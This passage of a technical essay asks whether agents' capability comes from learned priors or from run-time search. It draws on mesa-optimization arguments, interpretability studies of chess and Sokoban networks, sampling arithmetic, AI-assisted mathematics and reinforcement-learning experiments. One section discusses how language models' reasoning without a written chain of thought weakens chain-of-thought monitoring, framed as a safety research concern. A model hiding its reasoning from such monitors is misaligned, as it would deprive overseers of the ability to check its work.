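The model assumes that the N kinds of situation have nothing in common, but real situations overlap a lot. A driver who has learned to stop at red lights, for example, doesn't need a plan for each one. If 1,000 kinds fall into ten families, and one response works for a whole family, we should divide the tuning bits by ten instead of 1,000, and the best x drops from 100 to 5.

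Situations that need different answers can also share a method for finding them. Chess positions call for very different moves, yet Hubinger and colleagues note that tree search guided by rules of thumb works across all of them. Search has the advantage where much the same method finds very different answers, so the variety of an environment is a poor guide by itself to whether training will produce an agent that searches.

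The model's other large assumption is that f doesn't depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues defend it in a footnote, arguing that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in any environment, though they accept that f won't be completely independent of N. People who attribute most of an agent's optimization power to priors reject this assumption. They think a search is only as good as its shortcuts, and that training has to supply new shortcuts for each kind of situation.

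Suppose they are right and the cost of search rises in proportion to N. We can use f(x) = Nx²/10, which agrees with the earlier cost when N is 10. The power in each situation becomes

P/N − x²/10 + x

and the best x is 5 for every N up to 4,000, after which the budget can't pay for even that much. In an environment with 200 kinds of situation, the agent now gets 47.5 bits from tuned responses and 5 from search, where the original assumption gave it 100 bits from search alone. More variety makes this agent weaker everywhere, and its search never gets any stronger.

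The model also includes no penalty for computing at run time, although Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that limited computing must cap x somewhere. An agent that tried random plans until one scored 100 bits would need about 10³⁰ tries. Any real agent that gets 100 bits from search must therefore get most of them from shortcuts. Some shortcuts apply almost anywhere, such as solving an easier version of the problem first, while others, such as knowing about a certain bridge, apply to one city. If most of the bits come from widely applicable shortcuts, the original cost function is about right. If most come from local ones, the revised version is closer.

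### Vendrov and Wentworth on the cost of search

Hubinger and colleagues also make an argument based on compression. Listing every turn in a long maze takes a lot of information, while a program that can solve any maze is fairly short. If training favors compact solutions, it might produce the general maze-solver even when the training environment contains only one maze.

Ivan Vendrov, who writes about AI alignment, objected that the argument from compactness leaves out running time. A very short program can be extremely slow, like one that sorts a list by shuffling it until it is in order. A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each output, so any computation it uses to evaluate candidate plans can't go toward producing a better first guess. Hubinger and colleagues also expected a penalty on running time to work against inner search.

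Vendrov also doubts that training favours compact programs. In a comment on *What's General-Purpose Search*, Vendrov points out that researchers can shrink a model like GPT-3 only about twofold before its performance drops sharply. If training favoured policies that need few parameters, we might expect them to be able to shrink it ten- to a hundredfold. Lucius Bushnaq replied that twofold is already a lot, and that a network's spare capacity may not be in individual parameters that researchers can delete.

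Wentworth answers the point about running time by arguing that Vendrov misunderstands how search works. An efficient planner splits a problem, like the drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, into parts and compares few complete plans. Wentworth adds that search is recursive. Each leg of the drive is also a route-finding problem, so a routine that accepts any start and destination can call itself on every leg. One such routine takes up less space than a separate method for every subproblem.

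Thane Ruthenis, commenting on the same essay, argued that the world favours search because agents often face situations too new for them to have memorized a good response. If failure is fatal, agents that can't solve new problems die out, whether or not their policies are compact. Wentworth agreed that the essay had missed this. The argument is good, but a simple rule can also work in new situations, so novelty favours search only where no such rule exists. For example, a driver in a strange city can reach the airport by following the aeroplane signs, without planning anything.

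Vendrov was largely persuaded, and thought the existence of general methods for making shortcuts was a strong reason to expect inner search, despite the computing it uses. But Vendrov thought the argument from recursion applied only to recurrent networks, which can run the same layers repeatedly. Transformers, the standard design for language models, normally pass their input through a fixed series of layers once. Conjecture's essay raises the same doubt about search within a single pass, but points out that a model could spread a search over many passes by writing down intermediate results and reading them back.

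Wentworth and Vendrov meant partly different things by "search". Vendrov called a process search if it evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best. Wentworth's main criterion was that the process accepts many different goals. A network could easily meet one criterion without meeting the other.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked inside Leela for Vendrov's kind of search, or at least a component of it. They studied the engine's network without its tree search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that takes in a board and outputs a probability for each legal move. Even with a single pass per move, it plays at a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

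The study started with 900,000 chess puzzles that each have one winning move, and kept the 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of the rook move that follows, its internal information about h4 should affect the choice.

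To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, that greatly altered the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran the network on the original board while replacing its internal values for a single square with those from the altered board. Doing this in layer 10 for the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

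They also found a pathway that carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. About 1.5 million numbers control how information flows between squares in this network, and setting just one of them to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a probe, a small model that reads a network's internal values, and it identified the third move 92% of the time.

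The puzzles were a favourable sample because Jenner and colleagues chose positions where look-ahead was likely. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%, so part of what the network learned may be a special skill with sacrifices.

Search requires choosing between candidates, so following a single line of play doesn't qualify. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that a chess network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

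Hubinger and colleagues guessed that a network could play chess well without outside help only if it learned something like a tree search, and these results support that guess. They also suggested that a built-in search would make a learned one less useful, but Leela's network developed look-ahead even though it normally works alongside a tree search. This may be because it was trained on the moves that search chose, as few networks are.

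In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned to play Sokoban through reinforcement learning, with no built-in planning algorithm and no search to copy. In this game, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The researchers used probes to find internal values that represented concepts useful in planning, and examined how the agent combined these into a plan. Altering the plan directly changed the agent's behaviour. During training, the plans emerged together with an ability to benefit from extra computing time.

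The Sokoban agent's method resembled a bidirectional search, which works forward from the start and backward from the goal until the two halves meet. This saves effort, much as splitting the airport route at a bridge does. The agent's network is recurrent, the kind in which Vendrov expected such algorithms to appear.

### When the prior overrules the search

A network can search internally without always acting on the result. Sandmann and colleagues checked which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the winning move but the final output was a different move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved under otherwise similar selection rules.

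The network's look-ahead was working on the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on them, they found the same signs of future moves, with somewhat smaller effects. But 87.3% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Nearly half of the winning lines ended in checkmate.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a general preference for safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these. The later layers did give more weight to features such as king safety. When the researchers pushed the network's internal values away from these preferences, it found the winning move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning had already rated the position after the correct move higher than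 the position after the move the network chose.

This is some of the most direct evidence we have on how a prior and a search interact in one agent. It shows that we can't infer how an agent will behave just from finding a search algorithm inside it. It doesn't support the middle claim in general, because the network solved far more of the selected puzzles than it forgot. The experiments also provide little evidence about the strong claim, because the chess and Sokoban agents each had one game and one objective. They didn't show whether the agents' search would work for a different goal or in a different domain.

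### Reasoning that a language model doesn't write down

Language models handle a much broader range of tasks, but their computations are harder to see. Many write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), an OpenAI study by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examined, among other things, how well models reason without it. OpenAI has relied partly on these written steps to monitor its models, so reasoning that isn't written down is a safety concern.

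Wang and colleagues found that models reason better without a written chain of thought when their base model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. It is 2 raised to the average log loss in bits, so a perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations. Some changes to the architecture also improved reasoning without a chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 2026), a forum post, presents further evidence of a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and what their later versions can do without a chain of thought.

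On the priors view, we should expect this because pretraining is amortized optimization, and a model that has learned more of the patterns in human problem-solving needs fewer steps to reach an answer. But pretraining could also have taught the network to carry out those steps internally, as training taught the chess network Leela to look ahead. Both would give the same test score. To tell them apart, researchers would need to check whether intermediate steps appear inside the language model and affect its answer, as Jenner and colleagues did for Leela.

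The architectural changes may matter more for the argument between Vendrov and Wentworth. According to a press report that draganover cites, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends its input through the same layers repeatedly. If the report is correct, a leading language model now has the recurrence that Vendrov said transformers lack, and it could apply one stored routine to several subproblems in turn before it writes a word.

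## How much can search at run time add to a learned prior?

When an agent's first response fails, it can try again. How much the extra attempts help depends on how likely each one is to succeed and on whether the agent can tell if it is getting closer.

### Blind repetition

If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

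pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

because the agent fails only if all k attempts fail. Researchers use this measure for language models, including to test what reward training adds to a base model.

| Chance per attempt | 1,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

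As long as success remains unlikely, k attempts make it about k times as likely. Blind repetition therefore adds about log₂ k bits to what the prior supplies. A thousand attempts add about 10 bits, a million add about 20, and each further bit takes twice as many attempts. A better prior that raises the chance of success per attempt from one in a billion to one in a thousand also adds about 20 bits, the same as making a million times more attempts.

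We can't predict how much repeated attempts will help from a model's average score alone. Suppose a model gets 10% on a test with one attempt per question. If it has a 10% chance on every question, ten attempts raise the score to 65%. If it has a 20% chance on half the questions and no chance on the rest, ten attempts raise it to only 45%, and no number of attempts can raise it past 50%.

The formula also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, which is useful only to someone who can identify the right attempt.

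### Checking each step

A lock with nine dials of ten digits each has a billion combinations. A thief may need to try all of them if the lock opens only when every dial is right, but needs at most 90 tries if each dial clicks at its correct digit. Because of the clicks, those 90 tries provide all of the roughly 30 bits of optimization needed to open the lock, while 90 blind tries would provide only about 6.5.

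Guided search still works when the clicks are somewhat unreliable. If each click leads to the right digit nine times in ten, a run through all nine dials succeeds 39% of the time, and at least one of ten runs succeeds over 99% of the time. With 90 dials, though, a single run would succeed only about once in 13,000 tries. Repeated runs help only if the errors are independent, because if one dial always clicks at the wrong digit, every run fails.

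How much of a guided search's success is due to the search rather than the prior therefore depends on where the checks come from. Some come with the problem, like the rules that determine when a chess game is over. Others are learned, like a network's estimate of which player is winning, and then part of what looks like the contribution of search comes from the prior.

### Board games with and without search

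In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) measured one prior with and without search. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go only by playing against itself. Like the original AlphaGo, it uses a network to guide a tree search. The search spends more time on moves that the network favours or that have led to good positions, and the program then plays the move it explored most.

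Without search, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055, nearly as high as the 3,144 that an earlier version of AlphaGo, which beat the European champion in 2015, had with search. Searching for five seconds per move raised the network's rating by 2,130 points, to 5,185. A player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four, and under the Elo formula a 2,130-point lead corresponds to odds of about 200,000 to 1.

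These figures compare the contributions of the prior and search only during play. This network, like Leela's, had learned from the moves that search chose, so its prior was largely a product of search.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace search. Jones trained agents of a similar design on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 to play Hex, a game in which players compete to connect opposite sides of the board. Ten times more computation in training could replace about 15 times more at run time with no loss of strength. Jones also found that an agent with twice its opponent's computing power won about two games in three. The same win rate occurs in a toy contest where each player draws random numbers, with the number of draws proportional to computing power, and the highest number wins. Doubling the draws in this contest is worth one bit, as in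 blind repetition.

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) moved almost all of the search from play into training. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish, a chess engine that relies on search, spend 0.05 seconds scoring each legal move in each position. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the roughly 15 billion scores. The transformer played by picking the move with the highest predicted score. Its Lichess rating reached 2,895 in fast games against people, but only about 2,300 against other programs. The "without search" in the title applies only to play, since producing the training scores took about 24 years of engine time.

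The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found inside Leela's network suggests that a network playing "without search" may still search internally. Adding explicit search still helps. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz and colleagues (2024) added tree search to a language model trained on games, which then reached grandmaster level in chess while using about as much search per move as a human grandmaster.

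But search can also inherit a prior's mistakes. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a leading Go program. It won more than 97% of its games even when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman. The opponent had found a kind of position that KataGo's network misjudges, though it was not good at Go in general. Looking at more continuations doesn't help much when the network misjudges those as well.

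Board games suit search unusually well. The rules are exact, so a program can list every legal move and simulate 50 moves ahead without any error in the board position. A simulator that was right 99% of the time at each step would get all 50 steps right only 61% of the time. The rules also make clear who won. Someone planning a new company has none of these advantages, so we shouldn't expect search to add the equivalent of 2,000 Elo points to their skill at business.

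### Sampling and longer reasoning in language models

Programming is one of the fields where language models come closest to these conditions, because automatic tests can check the answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a model real software bugs to fix. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts. If each attempt had had a 15.9% chance of success on every bug, the model would have fixed practically all of them within 250 attempts. The bugs must therefore have varied widely in difficulty, with many too hard for the model to fix in a few hundred attempts.

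Without an automatic test of correctness, a system has to choose among its own answers. Brown and colleagues tried majority voting and learned scoring models. Both stopped improving after several hundred samples, even though correct answers kept appearing among the new samples.

A model can also use its computation on a single longer attempt. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported on o1, an early model trained to write a long chain of thought. On a 2024 mathematics competition, the older GPT-4o scored 12% and o1 scored 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scorer to choose among 1,000 answers raised it to 93%. Newer models have since surpassed these scores. Most of the gain from 12% to 93% came from the change of model, which combined new training with longer reasoning, so we can't credit all of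 it to run-time computation.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *s1*. Whenever their model was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait", which made it continue and often correct itself. This raised its score on the same competition from 50% to 57% without changing the model. Longer reasoning resembles the lock with clicking dials, since the model can correct a mistake before building on it, but here the feedback has to come from the model itself. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned. In some of these, irrelevant details distracted the models.

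### Combining a language prior with tree search

Some systems combine a language model with tree search in settings where there is no perfect simulator. Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PriorZero*, mainly on four text adventure games. An agent in these games reads a description of its surroundings, chooses actions such as going west, and may take many steps before it earns any reward.

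PriorZero's agent has two learned parts. A small language model supplies common sense about which actions are plausible, and a world model learns from play to predict what each action leads to and how much reward will follow. Tree search explores continuations that the world model predicts. The language model influences only the first step of each search, where its probabilities count equally with the world model's. Later situations exist only as numbers inside the world model, so the language model has no text to read.

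In one game, the agent kept entering a closet to the north and coming back out. The world model still favoured going north, but the language model put most of its probability on going west, towards the hallway. Combining the two got the agent out of the loop. The world model might eventually have learned this from more experience, but the language prior made that unnecessary.

Xiong and colleagues compared PriorZero with UniZero, a planner of the same design without a language model. PriorZero improved much sooner in two of the games and ended up ahead in the other two. When the researchers stopped training the language model that supplied the prior, the prior helped at first but later held the agent back.

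They also tried removing the tree search, and performance collapsed in both games they tested. The search also produces the examples that the world model learns from, so the collapse reflects worse training as well as the loss of search at run time. To measure the run-time contribution alone, they would have had to train the agent with search and then switch the search off, as Silver and colleagues did with AlphaGo Zero. They also ran each failed variant only once.

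Another test used BabyAI, a set of 18 grid-world levels with instructions such as fetching a coloured ball. PriorZero averaged 0.82 and UniZero 0.79. On one level, PriorZero scored 0.96 while UniZero learned nothing useful. If UniZero scored about zero there, that level alone would put PriorZero 0.05 ahead in the average. The actual lead was 0.03, so UniZero would have done slightly better on average across the other 17 levels. The language prior seems to have been decisive on one level and of no overall benefit on the rest.

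### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

Mathematics shares an advantage with games, because a computer can check a finished proof. In September 2026, OpenAI used this to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids with friction flow. The problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can "blow up", reaching unlimited speed in a finite time. The proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

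OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. They wrote about 130 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in the process. The manuscript is 166 pages long, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). If a page takes around 1,000 tokens, the agents wrote enough to fill about 800,000 complete manuscripts. That many blind attempts would have added just under 20 bits. Repetition alone would therefore probably have failed unless the model already had roughly a one-in-a-million chance of writing the whole proof in a single attempt.

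OpenAI did a good deal to guide the actual search. It gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, asking some to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can blow up. It also set them easier problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution to work from. Solving an easier version of the problem first is one of Wentworth's general methods for making shortcuts. Later, OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to summarize each group's most useful insights for the others. The successful group had received such a summary.

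The final check used Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Translating and verifying the proof took another 17 hours. This check makes the result trustworthy, but it couldn't have guided the search because the agents had already found the proof. OpenAI reports that the agents could run code, but doesn't specify how much they used formal checks to test individual steps during the search. If they did so often, Lean provided much of the feedback that guided them. Otherwise, they relied mostly on their own judgement of partial arguments, and much of the search's success came from the prior.

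Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already shown how to build a blowup from an infinite series of layers. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes each layer as a small, rapidly varying correction that the existing slower motion amplifies until the correction dominates and the next one can begin. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force was too rough to qualify for the prize. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI and a rival team, which had used AI to get a smooth force for the Euler equations, both relied heavily on this work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

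It is harder to establish how the agents used these ideas. They could search a stored copy of the internet, and their model had presumably learned a lot of mathematics in training. The proof offers little help. The mathematician James Maynard told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. An anonymous Belgian researcher complains in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that the manuscript lists only "OpenAI" as its author, so readers cannot tell who or what supplied the strategy.

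The rival team's work makes the prior harder to determine. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent about a year on related problems, partly using OpenAI's own models. OpenAI states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw this work before its release. It thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. If that happened, some of what looks like the contribution of search would have come from a prior that the two mathematicians helped to train.

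OpenAI also started only after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, suggests that knowing a solution exists might prompt a company to spend millions of dollars to find it first. Such a rumour contains almost no information about the proof, but it can determine whether anyone pays for the search. Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

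To find out how much each part contributed, someone would have to repeat the effort without it, for example by running the same agents without access to the human papers, or a single agent with the same number of tokens. OpenAI also switched to a further-trained version of its model partway through, so even within the 88 hours we can't separate the benefit of more search from that of a better prior.

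In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI heavily to prove that blowup can occur without any outside force. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) explains that they computed an approximate solution that blows up, then proved that an exact one exists close to it. Tao calls this one of the paths that mathematicians had expected to lead to the result, so at least the outline came from people. In the same month, Alpöge used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to prime numbers. It is much less clear where the ideas in that proof came from. The proof is enormous and exists only in Lean, and mathematicians are still extracting its strategy. Because Lean checks proofs so reliably, a search can succeed before anyone knows where its central idea came from.

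### Searching ten billion billion curves

A search for unusual elliptic curves used a test that took much less computation. An elliptic curve is a curve of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is, roughly, the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the solutions in which x and y are fractions. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and mathematicians don't know whether ranks have an upper limit.

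Noam Elkies of Harvard found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, but he and Zev Klagsbrun did not reach 29 until 2024. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Anthropic's Claude beat the record in days. Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced a curve of rank at least 30 in August 2026, and one of rank at least 31 soon after. Searchers have since found three curves of rank at least 32.

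Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who took part in the search, estimated that it covered roughly 10¹⁹ curves, according to *Transformation*, a weekly Quanta Magazine column. Three successes in 10¹⁹ correspond to about 61 bits. That is three times as many bits as blind repetition could have supplied within the Navier–Stokes budget, because testing a curve takes far less work than writing a proof.

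A claimed record is also easy to confirm. The Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's entry for *curve #302* lists 31 points, and anyone can use the equation to check that they lie on the curve, then calculate whether they are independent. Failing to find a 32nd independent point doesn't prove that there isn't one, so all these records are for a rank of "at least" some number.

The 61 bits don't include the contribution of Elkies's main idea, however. In 2006 Elkies discovered that slicing a particular surface in the right way produces curves of unusually high rank, and all the new records use this technique. The 10¹⁹ curves were therefore already a far better selection than random equations. Nobody seems to have calculated how many bits that selection was worth. Andrej Dujella of the University of Zagreb told Quanta Magazine that AI has become "a real participant in the search", but that a person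 built the geometric object behind the records two decades ago.

The middle claim, that most of the optimization power in present agents comes from the prior, is hard to apply here. Search contributed a huge number of bits, and the prior that made it feasible came largely from Elkies, whose technique anyone could look up. The published accounts also don't separate what the AI models did from what fast conventional programs did once written. Elkies's surface was the only useful one for decades. Then, starting in August, Li found several others that work about as well, which improved the starting point for every later search. If AI found them, it did more than speed up a search that people had designed, but Quanta Magazine credits them simply to Li.

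More searching may still turn up a curve of rank 33, but it can't show that ranks rise without limit. Blair Butler of the University of Sydney, whose team found one of the rank-32 curves, thinks that saying anything about a limit would take a new idea. After the August announcements, Butler's colleague Lewis Combes half expected a new record every week from someone demonstrating a secret method for producing arbitrarily high ranks. The records didn't come, and Combes sees no hint that any person or computer has such a method.

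## Does reinforcement learning give a language model new abilities or bring out old ones?

Repeated attempts help only if each one has some chance of success, and developers raise that chance through reinforcement learning. This training might teach a model new abilities or make it more reliable at things it could already do.

The AI researcher Shunyu Yao gives most of the credit to pretraining. In *The Second Half* (2025), Yao recalls that OpenAI once planned to turn the internet and the computer into games that agents could learn to play through reward. Its agents learned to play the video game Dota and control a robotic hand, but they never came close to using a computer or navigating the web. Agents that worked in one domain also failed to transfer to another. Yao thinks they lacked a prior, which language pretraining later supplied.

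Pretraining alone wasn't enough, however. In 2019, Yao trained an agent built on GPT-2, an early language model, to play text adventure games. The agent took millions of steps to improve at a single game, and this training didn't make it better at new ones. A person does much better at a new game by thinking first, for instance that the dungeon is dangerous and that a locked chest might contain a weapon. An agent that can write down such thoughts before it acts can use what it learned from text.

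Yao admits that this is puzzling in theory. Someone who picks at random between two boxes, one of which contains $1 million, wins $500,000 on average. Adding endless empty boxes reduces that average to nothing, and possible thoughts are like empty boxes because they don't change the world. Yao tentatively suggests that we have met these empty boxes in many other games, and that opening the right ones helps us find the money.

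The field has moved in the direction Yao describes. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, analysed over 2,000 publications on reinforcement learning and found that research had split into two branches, one of them dominated by language models. This history supports the weak claim that search needs a suitable prior, but it doesn't show whether reward training adds anything the prior lacked.

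### What happens when every attempt fails

Most research on this question uses problems that a program can mark, such as sums with known answers. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. Training then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

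Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4, so a rare success has a large effect. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so the advantages are all zero (a tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero) and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

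Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, calculate how often this happens. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

| Chance per attempt | Average number of groups of eight needed for one useful group |
|---|---|
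| 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 13 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 125 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 12,500 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1.25 billion |

When a problem is marked only on its final answer, a model gets no reward for partial progress. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because it played against itself, so every game had a winner to learn from. A language model working on a hard maths problem isn't guaranteed a correct attempt to learn from, and without pretraining it would almost never earn a reward.

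A model can still learn to solve a problem that it has always failed. Cai and colleagues' proof covers only what the rewards for one problem contribute to one update. Practice on easier problems might teach the model a method that also works on the hard one, which would raise p for the hard problem before the model had ever solved it.

### Base models given more attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each model up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For maths they used four models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from 7 to 32 billion parameters. They also tested models trained for programming and for maths problems with pictures.

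The reward-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models they started from caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, a smaller base model solved 23, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

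Yue and colleagues also followed one model through training on 2,000 maths problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

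After step 150, the one-attempt score rose much faster on the training problems than on new ones, so the model was partly overfitting. Overfitting may explain some of the lost coverage on new problems, but coverage also fell on the training problems.

The evidence that reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve is weaker than the evidence that it doesn't widen that range much. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms by the share of new problems the model solved at least once in 256 attempts. The trained models solved between 67.0% and 69.7%, and three of the six did slightly better than the base model, which solved 69.1%.

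Lucky guesses could inflate the results for large numbers of attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed problems that looked easy to guess and read the base model's reasoning on the hardest ones left. In five of the six cases they could judge, at least one correct answer had sound reasoning behind it. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests.

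Another test measured the probability that the base model assigned to the reward-trained model's answers. These answers were about as probable as the base model's own more typical ones, which suggests that training had not produced an unfamiliar way of reasoning. But the test used only two problems, with 16 answers from each model.

Other researchers had reported that reward training let a model solve four AIME problems that its starting model had failed in 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues report on the project page for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the starting model solved three of them within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a similar check on 29 grade-school maths problems that a small model got right only after training. The starting model solved all 29 within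 64 attempts, and its average chance of success on each attempt was 23.5%.

Learning from a stronger model had a different effect. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and it beat its base model no matter how many attempts both were given. The extra ability came from DeepSeek-R1's examples, which the base model would rarely have produced itself.

These experiments used fairly small models, and Yue and colleagues trained for at most a few hundred steps in the runs they did themselves. They don't claim that reward training can never extend a model's abilities, and they suggest that more training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might do so.

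### Gains from random rewards

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score even when the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such training, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Since random rewards can't teach mathematics, this looks like strong evidence that training brings out abilities a model already has.

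However, the gains depended on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems. One explanation is that Qwen had seen MATH-500 in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete the rest for 54.6% of the set, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards activate memorized answers rather than general reasoning.

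The prompt format also affects how large the gain from reinforcement learning appears. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen base models did much worse with the official chat format than without it. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought the models back to their scores without that format.

Shao and colleagues instead attribute the gains to clipping, which limits how far each update can change the model. They think clipping incidentally strengthens behaviour that was already likely, including reasoning in code, which helps with maths. Other researchers calculate that this effect is too small to explain the gains, which they attribute to the strength of the model.

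*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment that makes it unlikely that memorized answers explain every case. Researchers trained an OLMo-2 model on prompts of random tokens with random rewards, both with and without an instruction to solve a maths problem, and the results differed sharply. They attribute the difference to the instruction prompting useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforced.

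Results from training with random rewards show that a model can gain 20 points on an old test without any new ability. Correct rewards may work differently, since *Checking the Checkers* notes that only they gave stable gains on a test free of memorized problems.

### Matching reward training by sampling differently

Karan and Du show in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) that a base model can sometimes match a reward-trained one without further training or outside feedback. Their method samples answers from a "power distribution". They define it by raising the base model's probability for each complete answer to a power, such as the fourth, and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

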